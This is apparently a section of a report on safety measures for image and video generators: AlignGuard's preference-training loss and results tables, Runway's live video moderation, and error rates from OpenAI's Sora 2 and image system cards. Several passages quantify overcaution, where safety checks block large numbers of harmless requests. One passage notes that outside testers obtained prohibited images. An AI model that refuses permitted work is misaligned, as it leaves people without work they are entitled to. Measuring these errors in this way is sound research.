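L = −log σ( −B [d(x_s, p_u) − d(x_u, p_u)] ) − log σ( −B [d(x_s, p_s) − d(x_u, p_s)] )

The first term teaches the model to prefer the safe image when the prompt is unsafe. On its own, this rewards the model for ignoring part of a prompt, so the second term teaches it to prefer the safe image when the prompt describes that image.

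The table shows how often two classifiers flagged images generated from unsafe prompts. I2P is a set of human-written prompts that AlignGuard did not train on, and ESD is a concept-removal method from 2023. FID (lower is better) and CLIPScore (higher is better) are computed on images generated from harmless captions.

| Model | Unsafe, own test set | Unsafe, I2P | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
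| SD 1.5, original | 51% | 36% | 69.8 | 33.5 |
| SD 1.5, ESD | 22% | 25% | 73.0 | 29.6 |
| SD 1.5, AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 71.0 | 32.3 |
| SDXL, original | 49% | 31% | 68.9 | 35.6 |
| SDXL, AlignGuard | 9% | 8% | 75.2 | 34.7 |

AlignGuard removed more unsafe content than ESD and did less damage on Stable Diffusion 1.5. But the comparison was uneven because ESD received only the names of the seven categories. When Liu and colleagues gave ESD all 723 concepts, the model collapsed. They measured damage with FID and CLIPScore, which missed much of it in Yousaf and colleagues' tests, so AlignGuard's effect on counts and colors is unknown.

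Using a black image as the preferred image, instead of a safe version of the scene, left 21% of outputs unsafe and raised the FID to 85.4. Leaving out the second term of the loss raised the unsafe share from 7% to 16% and made harmless pictures worse.

Training a separate set of added weights for each of the seven categories also helped. Liu and colleagues merged the sets by keeping the version of each neuron that most often had the strongest response across a sample of unsafe prompts. The merged model produced unsafe images for 4% to 9% of prompts, depending on the category, compared with 16% to 22% for a single set trained on all seven categories.

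This approach may need changes for token-based generators. *VCE* (2025) reports that applying DPO directly for safety can make their training unstable.

### Moderating live video

A check on the finished result works only if nobody sees the output before the check is complete. With live video, the viewer watches each frame as the model generates it. McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, describes the system that Runway, a company that makes video generators, designed for this problem and announced in September 2026:

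1. A fast check examines the prompt and any other input.
2. As the video plays, the software sends frames to CoPE-B, a classifier from the company Zentropi. It has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion at a time, which makes it fast.
3. If the classifier finds prohibited content, the software halts the stream.
4. Before the user can download or share the video, a final check covers the whole clip, because a frame that seems harmless alone can be a problem in context.

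The classifier takes less than half a second on average. In Runway's tests, the input check blocked most of the worst content, but borderline requests sometimes produced glimpses of prohibited content before the stream stopped. McDowell says in one place that these glimpses last less than a second and in another that they last less than half a second. Some could last longer, since the classifier's time is an average.

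The gap between checks adds to the delay. The sample output in Google Cloud's *Live explicit content detection* shows a similar service rating a stream about once a second. If a classifier checked one frame per second and took half a second each time, prohibited content could stay on screen for up to 1.5 seconds, or 36 frames at 24 frames per second.

Unlike constrained decoding, which blocks a bad token before it enters the text, Runway's software may act after the viewer has already seen a prohibited frame. It also ends the video instead of redirecting it. A short broadcast delay would let the classifier check each frame before the viewer sees it, but the video would then respond more slowly to the user.

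A ban is in one way easier to check on unfinished output than a condition such as "exactly three cats". As long as no prohibited frame has appeared, the video can still continue harmlessly, so the checker doesn't need to predict whether a valid ending exists. The exception is violations that depend on context, where later frames may make earlier ones a problem. The final check can stop the user from sharing such a clip, but by then the user has already seen it.

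Repeated checks also create more chances to stop a harmless video. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless frame in 1,000 and its errors were independent, checking once per second would interrupt about 6% of one-minute streams and 45% of ten-minute streams. Neighboring frames look alike, so the errors would tend to cluster and the real figures would probably be lower.

### Weighing the two errors

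A stricter check lets less prohibited content through but usually blocks more harmless content. OpenAI measured both errors for Sora 2, using outputs from a version of the model without refusals. The table shows OpenAI's figures converted into error rates.

| Category | Prohibited content missed | Harmless content blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity or sexual content, no real likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
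| Nudity or sexual content, real likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |

The self-harm check missed prohibited content least often and blocked harmless content most often, as a deliberately strict setting would. But the extremism check did better than the violence check on both measures, so strictness doesn't explain every difference.

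Harmless requests greatly outnumber prohibited ones in ordinary use, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. Suppose one in 1,000 videos contains prohibited violence. Out of a million videos, a check with the error rates in the table would block 951 of the 1,000 prohibited ones and about 30,000 harmless ones, so about 97% of the blocked videos would be harmless. The actual share is probably lower because OpenAI's test prompts came from deliberate attempts to break the rules, and the harmless outputs they produced were probably harder to judge than typical videos.

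*OVERT* (2025) is a public test for these false alarms in image generators. It has 4,600 harmless prompts that seem risky and 1,785 unsafe ones. A system that refused everything would score perfectly on the unsafe prompts but fail all the harmless ones.

OpenAI's recent image system cards measure only the prohibited content that gets through. In the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the two new models showed an unsafe image for 1.09% and 1.41% of prompts designed to produce one, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences is statistically significant. The model with the lower rate also had slightly fewer requests blocked than Images 2.0 (21.9% compared with 23.1%), so stricter blocking doesn't seem to explain its result. The card includes no test on harmless requests, so it doesn't show how often the system refuses them.

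The averages also combine categories with very different results. For political prompts, the better model drew a safe image 90% of the time and the checks blocked 9% of requests. For sexual prompts, it drew a safe image only 10% of the time and the checks blocked 89%, so protection in that category depends almost entirely on blocking.

In 2026, outside testers still obtained prohibited images from leading systems, including ChatGPT, according to CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts*. Even a small error rate can let many prohibited images through on widely used services. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one in a million were prohibited and got past every check, users would see 4,000 of them each week.
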